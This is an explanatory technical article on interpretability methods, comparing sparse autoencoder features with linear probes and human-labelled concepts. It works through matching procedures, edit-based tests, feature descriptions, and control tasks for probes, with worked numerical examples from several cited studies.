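# Checking learned features against supervised probes and human concepts

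## Features, probes and human concepts as three kinds of evidence

Interpretability researchers try to find out what a trained neural network has learned by examining the numbers it computes internally. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks those numbers down into thousands of components, or features, without being given any concepts to look for. Many of the features look meaningful. For example, one may be active on Arabic script and another on words beginning with "w". But nobody has a list of the concepts a trained network uses, so researchers can't check the learned features against one.

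Researchers therefore compare the features with two other kinds of evidence. One is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from the network's activations. The other is human annotation, in which people label the concepts that each example shows.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position, such as a word fragment or a patch of an image. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-70M, a small language model in which the activation passed from layer to layer has 512 numbers. Interpreting an activation one number at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP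 requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Each neuron then takes part in many concepts. This is still a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to unrelated things for other reasons too.

A sparse autoencoder looks for those combinations. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a longer list of feature activations,

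$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big),$$

and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The matrix $W_e$, the offsets $b_e$ and $b_d$ and the vectors $d_i$ are all learned, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over a very large number of activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)| .$$

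The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes most feature activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The vectors $d_i$ have length one because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ in proportion, without making the activations sparser. Later designs replace the penalty with other sparsity rules. TopK keeps only the K largest feature activations for each input, BatchTopK sets a similar limit across a whole batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature.

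A feature is one unit of this network. It has a fixed decoder direction $d_i$ and an activation strength $f_i(x)$ that depends on the input. The number of features, called the dictionary size, usually exceeds the length of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. One of their features is active mainly on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments the model reads) but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active.

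The loss has no term for meaning, so it can be lower for features the network doesn't use. For example, if we ignore the offsets, a dictionary containing the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild the activation (2, 1) exactly with strengths of 2 and 1 on the first two directions, or with strengths of 1.25 on (1, 0) and 1.25 on (0.6, 0.8). Both solutions use two features, but the L1 penalty is lower for the second because its strengths add up to 2.5 instead of 3. If the network had built this activation out of (1, 0) and (0, 1), the loss would be lower for the wrong solution.

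The same ambiguity exists at full scale. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, point out that many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, and that small changes in sparsity, dictionary size or initialisation can produce very different ones. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder was working, like test loss elsewhere in machine learning, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on several signs, including whether the features seemed interpretable on inspection.

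Researchers can measure how many directions an autoencoder recovers by generating artificial data from directions they chose themselves. They can't compute this percentage for a real language model, because they don't know the correct directions in advance. Even with artificial data, recovery depends heavily on the settings. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), reports one such experiment with 128 known directions, in which a TopK autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them at K = 20 and 23.4% at K = 50.

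People usually see a feature only through its feature description, a short account of what the feature responds to. In the procedure Cunningham and colleagues followed, a language model reads passages on which the feature is active and writes the description. A language model then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on other passages, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Among the first five features in one of their dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, a weak negative correlation. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis, which is weakly supported if it rests only on a few strongly activating examples.

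### Linear probes and concept sets

A linear probe begins with the concept. A researcher collects examples with and without it, runs them through the network, and fits a linear classifier to the resulting activations. The commonest choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}},$$

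and picks $w$ and $b$ to minimise $-\sum \left[\, y \log p(x) + (1-y)\log(1-p(x)) \,\right]$, where $y$ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The vector $w$ is the probe's direction. A cruder method needs no optimisation. It subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from the average activation of the positive ones,

$$w = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-},$$

which gives the difference-in-means direction.

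Difference in means and logistic regression can give different directions even when the data are clean. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) attributes this to properties that vary independently of the concept in the data, but whose directions are not at right angles to it. Suppose that the presence of a concept adds (1, 0) to an activation and its absence subtracts (1, 0), while an unrelated property adds or subtracts (1.2, 1.6). If all four combinations are equally common, the unrelated property averages out, and the difference in means points exactly along (1, 0). But classifying by this direction with a cut-off at zero gets half the cases wrong. For example, one of the positive cases lands at (−0.2, −1.6), on the negative side. Logistic regression points along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the unrelated property, and classifies every case correctly. It is therefore the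 better classifier here, even though its direction is a worse match for what the network adds when the concept is present.

Marks and Tegmark found that the simpler difference-in-means probes generalised to new datasets about as well as other probes, and that intervening on their directions had more effect on the model's outputs. They also give a corrected version for test data that resemble the training data. It multiplies the direction by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which tilts the decision boundary to allow for unrelated properties.

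Probes need labels, and so does any direct check of a feature against human categories. A concept set is a collection of examples that people, or a model standing in for them, have labelled for the presence or absence of named concepts. For images, the labels are often attributes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use bird photographs labelled with attributes such as belly pattern. For text, Marks and Tegmark used templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" to write true and false statements, and added negated versions of them. Without the negations, a probe for truth could succeed by detecting that a city and a country are closely associated. Biologists already have large concept sets. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, describe an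 analysis that found strong associations between a protein model's features and functional annotations in UniProt, a public protein database. The analysis was based on Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what gene products do.

### AUC, F1 and cosine similarity

Most of the comparisons come down to one of these numbers.

AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the example above, the difference-in-means direction gives the positive examples scores of 2.2 and −0.2 and the negative examples scores of 0.2 and −2.2. The positive example scores higher in three of the four positive-negative pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

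F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of positive examples detected). If 80 images in a collection show stripes, and a feature is active on 50 images, 40 of them striped, then precision is 0.8, recall is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.62.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and 0.8 for the vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, −0.6).

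The choice between AUC, F1 and cosine similarity matters because each uses different information. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks the examples, whereas F1 needs a cut-off. Klotz and colleagues count a feature as present whenever its activation is above zero, which is simple but ignores how strong the activation is. Strength is informative for the Arabic-script feature, since only 25% of tokens are Arabic script when the feature is barely active, but 98% are when its activation is above 5. Cosine similarity uses no examples. The two probe directions above have a similarity of 0.8, yet one classifies every example correctly and the other only half of them.

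### What each method assumes about directions

Probes and sparse autoencoders both rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. If $\phi$ is the direction for a concept, the product $\phi \cdot x$ approximately measures how strongly the concept is present in activation $x$, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to $x$ should change the network's behaviour accordingly. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the strong claim that linear features are the best representation of every concept from the weak claim that only some concepts have such a representation. They take the success of probes and steering (adding a direction to activations to change what a model produces) as support for the weak version. They cite cases where features interact nonlinearly or spread over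 several subspaces as evidence against the strong version. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

A probe assumes only that one concept, the one with labels, can be read by a linear rule at one layer. It assumes nothing about the rest of the activation. A sparse autoencoder assumes much more, because it treats the whole activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Chiaburu and colleagues list the usual conditions: there are more directions than dimensions, the directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at a time. They argue that these conditions are at most necessary. A dictionary can satisfy all of them and still consist of directions that correspond to nothing a person would recognise.

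Using human labels requires no assumption about the network's geometry, but it does assume that the annotators' categories are worth looking for, and the network may use different ones. The other two methods both assume that a concept corresponds to a single direction, which limits what their agreement can establish. If a feature and a probe give the same direction, that is some evidence about which direction goes with the concept, but it is poor evidence that the network represents the concept by a single direction, since neither method could have returned anything else.

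### From labelled units to learned dictionaries

Researchers were checking internal units against human labels before the sparse autoencoders now in use. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested single units of image networks against Broden, a collection of images in which most concepts have pixel-level labels, including 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part. For each unit, they took the image regions with the top 0.5% of its activations and divided the area where these overlapped the labelled regions by the total area that either covered. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if this ratio exceeded 0.04. When they rotated one layer's coordinates at random, the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information and a linear probe would have done just as well on it. A probe's success in reading a concept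 from a layer therefore doesn't show that any single unit lines up with that concept. The method also gives a low score to a unit that tracks a sensible concept missing from Broden, and every later comparison with labels has the same limitation.

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents TCAV, a method in which the user supplies a concept as a set of examples, such as photographs of striped things. TCAV trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on these examples from its activations on random images, and keeps the vector perpendicular to the decision boundary. This vector is a probe direction. TCAV then computes the share of images of a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the vector raises the network's score for that class. Because a random handful of images also yields a vector, Kim and colleagues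 repeated the training, typically 500 times, and discarded concepts that gave inconsistent results. Meanwhile, language researchers were training probes for syntax and sentence length, mostly between 2016 and 2019. Cunningham and colleagues and Bricken and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to language models in 2023, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) extended them to GPT-4.

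With features, probes and labels all available for the same activations, there are three pairs to compare.

| Comparison | What is compared | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Feature with label | The inputs on which a feature is active, and the inputs that annotators marked for a concept | F1 or AUC |
| Probe with label | The probe's scores on examples outside its training set, and the labels of those examples | AUC or accuracy |
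| Feature with probe | How well each detects the same concept, and the decoder direction against the probe direction | Difference in AUC or F1; cosine similarity |

Researchers don't expect every feature to match a human concept, because a dictionary may hold many thousands of features and a concept set only a few hundred names. Rocchi and colleagues therefore use supervised concepts as a partial reference. They test whether some small group of features can reproduce the labelled concepts, and they leave the remaining features unjudged. A group is often necessary because a general feature can be inactive on examples that a more specific one covers, which researchers call feature absorption. The probe and the labels are not independent evidence, because the probe learned its direction from labels of the same kind.

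## Matching learned features to human-labelled concepts

The simplest way to compare features with human concepts is to take one labelled concept at a time and search the dictionary for the feature that fits it best. Klotz and colleagues do this for photographs. For each attribute, they compute F1 between the labels and the images on which a feature is active at all, and keep the feature with the highest score:

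$$i^*(a) = \arg\max_i F_1(y_a, z_i).$$

Here $y_a$ is a list with one entry per image, which is 1 if annotators marked attribute $a$ as present and 0 otherwise. The list $z_i$ also has one entry per image, which is 1 if feature $i$ is active on that image and 0 otherwise.

The search always returns a best feature, even from a useless dictionary, so the score matters more than the match. The search runs separately for each attribute, so one feature can be the best match for several. For example, "yellow head", "yellow crown" and "yellow throat" might all match a single feature for yellow.

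Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore activation strength because, in their view, a feature that activates at different strengths for different concepts hasn't separated them. They also tried a matching method that uses activation strength. On everyday scenes, it did about as well as the method that ignores strength at small and medium dictionary sizes, but on bird attributes its scores stayed close to those of an untrained autoencoder.

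### Matching a group of features to one concept

A single feature may be a poor match because the autoencoder has divided the concept among several features (feature splitting). Klotz and colleagues therefore introduce Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which builds a small group of features for each attribute. The procedure keeps a list of the positive examples that the group has not yet covered, called the residual. At the start the group is empty and the residual contains every positive example. Each round then has four steps:

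1. Score every feature against the residual and pick the highest.
2. Remove from the residual all the images on which that feature is active.
3. Count the group as active on an image if at least one of its features is active there (a logical OR).
4. Compute the group's F1 with the original labels. If it has not risen, discard the new feature and stop.

The procedure also stops when the group reaches a maximum size, which is three in most of the experiments.

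Suppose there are ten images and the attribute is present in images 1 to 5. The dictionary has three features.

| Feature | Active on images | F1 with the labels | F1 with the residual after picking A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The procedure picks A first, which leaves images 4 and 5 in the residual. B had the lowest score at the start, but it covers both of these images with only one error, so it comes next. Together, A and B are active on images 1 to 6. Their precision is 5/6 and their recall is 1, so F1 rises to 0.91. The residual is now empty, and adding C would lower F1 to 0.71, so the procedure stops. If we had taken the two features with the best individual scores, we would have chosen A and C. Their joint F1 is 0.67, which is worse than A alone, because C mostly repeats A and adds three errors.

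For the first step, Klotz and colleagues recommend a variant of F1 that gives more weight to precision:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,PR}{\beta^2 P + R}, \qquad \beta = 0.5,$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Later features can make up for positives that an earlier one misses, but with OR they can't undo its false alarms. In the example, the change to $\beta = 0.5$ widens A's lead over C from 0.08 to 0.28.

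The paper's formula for the final score joins the features with AND instead of OR. This looks like a misprint, since both the algorithm and the later test with edited images use OR. With AND, the pair in the example would score zero because A and B are never active on the same image.

Because the method combines features with OR, it can repair only some kinds of splitting. It can reassemble a concept that the autoencoder divided by case, such as striped bellies on small birds and on large ones, but not one divided into components. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with a "striped belly" that is split into one feature for stripes and another for the belly region, but a group of those two features would also be active on striped wings and plain bellies.

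### Results on bird attributes and everyday objects

The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011, which has labels for 312 attributes describing the colour, shape and pattern of different parts of the bird. Klotz and colleagues also used COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. They ran both sets of images through CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with captions, and DINOv2, a vision model trained on images alone. They then trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders on the resulting activations, using one vector per image. Matryoshka autoencoders learn a series of nested dictionaries. Dictionary sizes ranged from 128 to 4,096.

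A search through 4,096 features will turn up a better match by chance than a search through 128. To correct for this, Klotz and colleagues ran the same matching on an autoencoder with random weights and subtracted its average F1 from the trained autoencoder's. The random autoencoder's score rose steadily with dictionary size in every combination of dataset and vision model, so uncorrected scores would have favoured large dictionaries even if they had learned nothing in training.

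They also trained a logistic regression probe for each attribute on the original activations and treated its score as an upper bound. The score is a ceiling in practice, but an OR of several features could in principle do better, because it is a different kind of rule from a linear one.

Groups of features matched the labels better than single features for all four types of autoencoder. But on the bird attributes with CLIP, all four scored well below the probes. The information was in the activations, but the autoencoders had not isolated it in one to three features. Scores were higher on COCO, which Klotz and colleagues attribute to its smaller set of more distinct concepts.

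The order in which the procedure picks features also made a large difference. With groups of ten features from Matryoshka autoencoders on COCO, the procedure gave corrected scores of 0.34 and 0.40 at dictionary sizes of 256 and 2,048, while taking the ten best individual matches gave only 0.08 and 0.16. When Klotz and colleagues allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half the attributes used five or fewer. They suggest that the autoencoder has not properly learned an attribute that needs more than ten.

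A larger dictionary didn't always improve the score. On the bird attributes with CLIP, Matryoshka scored best with 256 features and BatchTopK with 512, and both scored lower with larger dictionaries. Their reconstruction error on test images also grew with dictionary size, which suggests overfitting. TopK's score rose up to 2,048 features and then fell, while JumpReLU's was still rising at 4,096.

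Low scores have different causes, including wrong labels. For "orange upperparts", the four images that most strongly activated the matched group all showed orange birds, but three had negative labels. In those three the colour was on the underside, so the features had captured orange but not its location. For "striped breast", one of the top images was clearly striped but had the wrong label. For "purple underparts", none of the top four images showed the attribute. Klotz and colleagues suggest that it was too rare in the photographs for the autoencoder to learn a feature for it.

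The scores at least separate trained features from random ones, which some common measures cannot do. The MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. It changed little when Klotz and colleagues replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. Another measure, of how well the features preserve which images are neighbours, was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

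### Editing one attribute at a time

A feature can match a label without representing the labelled attribute, because it may respond to something that usually appears with that attribute. Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of images that differ in one attribute. They gave an image-editing model a photograph of a bird and a reference photograph showing the desired attribute, and asked it to make a change, such as turning a solid breast pattern into a spotted one, while keeping the bird's identity, pose and background. For the everyday scenes in COCO, they only removed objects, because adding them could produce unrealistic scenes, such as a car in a dining room. After checking, they kept 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 COCO pairs. People inspected all of these COCO pairs but only some of the bird pairs. A blind recheck suggested that about 10% of the uninspected bird edits were faulty.

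The test asks whether the group of features $S$ matched to an attribute switches on or off with the edit. For one pair of images, the response is

$$\delta = \max_{i \in S} \hat{z}_i - \max_{i \in S} z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ and $\hat{z}_i$ are 1 if feature $i$ is active before and after the edit, and 0 if not. The response is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off, and 0 if nothing changes. The score is the average response for added attributes minus the average response for removed ones. For example, if the group for the added pattern switches on in 60% of pairs, the group for the removed pattern switches off in 50%, and neither ever moves the wrong way, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The maximum is 2 for the bird images and 1 for COCO, where nothing is added.

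Untrained autoencoders and random activations scored close to zero. To see whether trained features were merely unstable, Klotz and colleagues also looked at attributes that the edit should not have changed. The matched groups for these attributes still switched on or off in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on the bird images. Klotz and colleagues regard these rates as low. Although 21% is not negligible, random switching can't produce a high score, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

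On the bird images with CLIP, the edit score closely followed the matching score for BatchTopK and Matryoshka, but not for TopK. As the TopK dictionaries grew towards 2,048 features, they matched the labels increasingly well, but their response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the larger dictionaries contained features that correlate with the attributes without representing them.

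This could happen if nearly all the birds with spotted breasts in the collection belonged to two species. A feature for one of those species would then match "spotted breast" well, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain such a feature. But the feature wouldn't respond to the edit, which changes the breast and not the species. Klotz and colleagues didn't test this explanation for the bird attributes, but they found a similar case on COCO. In a TopK dictionary of 2,048 features, the feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four tennis scenes, one of which had no visible ball.

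The edited images may also be a problem. Ordinary image classifiers trained on the original photographs did worse on the edited ones too, with average F1 over the bird attributes falling from 0.42 to 0.28. But every dictionary was tested on the same images, so poor edits would explain the decline with dictionary size only if features in larger dictionaries were more sensitive to them. This decline also depends on the vision model, since it was less steep for groups of TopK features trained on DINOv2.

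On COCO with CLIP, matching scores rose with dictionary size and then levelled off at 512 to 1,024 features. The edit scores of TopK and BatchTopK fell beyond that range, while JumpReLU's declined only at 4,096 and Matryoshka's kept improving up to 2,048. Across all the autoencoders, higher matching scores on the bird labels tended to go with higher edit scores. On COCO, there was no such relationship for groups of features, and the relationship was negative for single features. A matching score alone is therefore not enough to choose a dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes and using both tests together.

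### ConceptScope and broader visual categories

In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) report much better matches. They trained an autoencoder on CLIP's activations for patches of ImageNet photographs, and averaged each feature's activation over the patches of an image. For each attribute in six other labelled datasets, they used the training images to find the single feature and activation threshold that gave the highest F1, then scored that feature on test images.

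For comparison, two image-captioning models captioned each test image, and a language model classified whether each caption implied the attribute. The table gives the average F1.

| Dataset | Kind of concept | Best feature | LLaVA-NeXT captions | BLIP-2 captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| DTD | Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
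| CelebA | Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| RAF-DB | Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Stanford40 | Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Average | | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.43 |

Choi and Lim's average of 0.72 isn't comparable with Klotz and colleagues' scores, because their task is easier in several ways. Many of the categories are broad, and a whole image often belongs to just one of them, whereas CUB separates the colour of a bird's upperparts from that of its underparts. A tuned threshold can exclude weak activations that a threshold of zero would count as detections. Choi and Lim also didn't subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder, although scoring on separate test images removes much of the advantage of searching through many features.

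The comparison with captions also does not show how much of the available information the features capture. The captioning models had no labelled examples to learn from, whereas the labels determined both the choice of feature and its threshold. A caption may also leave out an attribute that the model could recognise if prompted. Choi and Lim note, for instance, that captions often reduce "dotted pattern" to "pattern". The result does show that a single feature can be a usable detector for many everyday visual categories, even on datasets the autoencoder was not trained on.

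Choi and Lim also report a correlation of 0.71 between the features' activations and how closely CLIP's representations of an image and the category name match. This is weaker evidence than the labels provide, because the features were trained on CLIP's activations.

### Feature descriptions as a second human standard

Labels cover only the concepts that somebody chose to annotate. Feature descriptions can cover any concept, so they offer a second way to compare features with human concepts. But when a language model both writes the description and makes the predictions from it, humans set the standard only indirectly.

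Chiaburu and colleagues adapted Cunningham and colleagues' procedure for text to images. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and had a vision-language model caption each patch. A language model then read the captions from five images that strongly activated a feature, together with the activation on each patch, and wrote a description of the feature. The model used this description to predict the activations on ten more images, five that strongly activated the feature and five chosen at random. The average score, again a correlation, was 0.35 for one autoencoder and fell to −0.01 when they shuffled the captions, so the captions carry relevant information.

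To check the score against human judgment, participants did the same two tasks as the language model. The language model and the participants tended to do well on the same images, with a correlation of 0.62. But this figure is based on only 14 images and two features, one for branches and one for water, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model also predicted both features better than the average participant did. The study provides only weak support for using a language model in place of a person.

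Chiaburu and colleagues then calculated the description score and six common measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. All the autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, explaining at least 89% of their variance. Yet the average description score was never above 0.43, and was 0.02 in one case. Neither the description score nor the MonoSemanticity score correlated strongly (at least 0.6 in either direction) with any other measure.

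Three pairs of the other measures did correlate strongly, but two of those correlations had the opposite sign from the one expected. The autoencoders with the fewest active features had the most similar feature directions, although sparse activity is supposed to go with directions nearly at right angles. This pattern mostly reflects differences between the three types of autoencoder in the study. The standard ReLU type had about half of its features active at once, which is too many to be considered sparse, so the result may not carry over to better-trained dictionaries.

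Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found much closer agreement between their own measure and the MonoSemanticity score. Their measure takes pairs of images that activate a feature and divides the number of features active on both images by the number active on either. Its correlation with the MonoSemanticity score was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 autoencoders trained on DINOv3, but the agreement was less consistent for CLIP. They attribute this to the MonoSemanticity score's use of a vision model to measure how similar two images are. Even random pairs of images have an average cosine similarity of 0.52 in CLIP, compared with 0.07 in DINOv3, and this inflates the score.

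The two studies are compatible, since Filus and Pokuciński compare features within one autoencoder whereas Chiaburu and colleagues compare averages across autoencoders. A measure that works well for comparing features could be useless for comparing autoencoders. Neither of the measures that agreed involves a human concept. Both measure how closely the images that activate a feature resemble one another, and a feature for the colour red might score badly on both because red things appear in all kinds of scenes.

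### When a label and a description disagree

A feature can match human labels well and still have a misleading description. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for the best single feature for each of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, using the language model Gemma-2-9B and a dictionary of about 131,000 features. For each task, they tried the 128 features whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. The best feature for a task about recognising Italy had an AUC of 0.989, but a language model described it as "names of researchers and scientific authors".

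Kantamneni and colleagues treat the description as wrong, and an AUC that high would be very hard to reach by luck. One possible explanation is that the passages that most strongly activate the feature happen to be lists of authors with Italian names. Somebody reading only those passages could easily notice the authors and miss the nationality, and we would never have picked this feature as a detector for Italy from the description alone. The task shows that the feature separates Italy from the other examples in that dataset, but it doesn't show what else the feature responds to in ordinary text, so we might wrongly assume from the AUC alone that it responds only to Italy.

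A mismatch can be harmless. In the same study, the best feature for recognising male historical figures was described as "references to female individuals". A classifier can give this feature a negative weight, so that its absence counts as evidence that the person is male. The F1 search described at the start of this section would miss such a feature, because it counts only activity as a sign that the concept is present.

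### Features that match no label

Each of the 312 bird attributes is matched to at most three features, so at least 3,160 of the dictionary's 4,096 features are left unmatched. Some of these may be noise or artefacts of the autoencoder's training. Others may respond to real patterns that the annotators had no reason to record. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched features capture backgrounds and low-level visual properties, but they didn't test this.

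Missing labels can also make a correct detector look bad. In *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1*, Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. The probes were trained to find helices, a common structural element, and scored against two sets of labels. A program called DSSP labels every position in a protein from its structure, whereas SwissProt, the expert-curated part of UniProt, records only regions that experiments have characterised. The helix probes reached an F1 of 0.85 with the DSSP labels and 0.41 with SwissProt. DSSP labelled 90% of the apparent false alarms under SwissProt as helices, compared with 36% of unannotated positions overall. Features scored against incomplete labels have the same problem, so a low score is a lower bound.

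Where good labels exist, a probe is usually the better detector. In the same model, the best single feature scored 0.73 for helices and 0.51 for strands, another structural element, while the probes scored 0.85 and 0.82. Jedryszek and colleagues therefore suggest that autoencoders are most useful for proposing concepts that nobody has labelled, which probes can't do because they need labels. The researchers cite a companion study that found features for functional patterns absent from SwissProt, including a histidine motif at the active site of kinases.

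A plausible description doesn't show that an unmatched feature represents a new concept. Among thousands of features, some will seem meaningful by chance. Jedryszek and colleagues warn that picking the best of many features inflates scores, especially for rare concepts, so they call for independent validation.

One way to validate the approach is to hide some labels and check whether the features recover the attributes those labels describe. Choi and Lim did this with datasets in which each class of image tends to appear with a particular background or other unrelated attribute. Their method uses the class labels but not the attribute labels. It looks for features that are unusually active on a class but not needed to recognise it, then retrieves the ten test images that activate them most. On NICO++, a dataset built for this kind of test, 73% to 74% of the retrieved images showed the hidden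 attribute, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

The same method also found patterns in ImageNet that the class labels don't record. For example, about 75% of the leatherback sea turtle images show the animal on a beach and only 15% show it underwater. Anyone can check this by looking at the photographs. A protein feature with no counterpart in SwissProt is harder to confirm, because that may require a new experiment.

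## Whether probes and labels capture the intended concept

When a feature scores badly against a set of labels, or worse than a probe trained on them, the problem may be the labels or the probe rather than the feature. The labels can be wrong, and a probe can score well by memorising answers or by detecting something that occurs alongside the concept instead of the concept itself.

### Control tasks

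Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe memorising. They trained probes on vectors from ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in a sentence, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45 tags. Many words have the same tag almost everywhere. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which applies the test to other languages, points out that a probe could learn that "walk" is a verb without using any information about the word's role in the sentence.

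The test has four steps:

1. Give each distinct word a random tag, drawing the tags in roughly the proportions found in the real data.
2. Relabel every sentence with these tags, so that a word has the same tag wherever it appears.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the new labels and measure its accuracy on test sentences.
4. Subtract this accuracy from the probe's accuracy on the real task.

If "walk" happens to draw the tag for adjectives, it counts as an adjective in both "they walk" and "a long walk". Grammar can't predict this, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in accuracy selectivity:

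$$\text{selectivity} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{control}} .$$

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task but was far better at learning random tags, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. This favours comparing features with linear probes, although even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags. Dropout, a common way to stop neural networks from memorising, didn't reliably help.

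Selectivity depends on the activations as well as the probe. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which helps the probe predict both real and random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to selectivity on these grounds. A probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This would make it the least selective probe in the study, but other experiments in the same paper suggested the opposite. The activations don't contain the random tags, but they do contain each word's identity, which is enough to look up its tag. A high score on random tags therefore doesn't prove that the probe alone is responsible for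 it.

Recent versions of the test check whether probes rely on a shortcut available in the data. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives every activation at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on the shuffled labels in all 50 cases, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must be using information besides position.

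### Random concept sets and the choice of examples

TCAV needs a similar check, because even a random set of images yields a concept vector. When activations have thousands of dimensions, a linear classifier can usually separate any two small sets of images, and the vector it finds may seem to matter for a class. For example, if the network's "zebra" score rises in much the same direction for every zebra image, a meaningless vector will tend to raise the score for nearly all of them or nearly none.

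The remedy is to compare the concept's scores with those of random images treated as a concept. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes this comparison as a two-sided t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than the variation between runs would explain. Suppose photographs of stripes score close to 0.9 for zebras in repeated runs, while random sets score anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, averaging 0.5. Stripes would pass given enough runs, but a concept that averaged 0.55 with the same spread as the random sets probably wouldn't.

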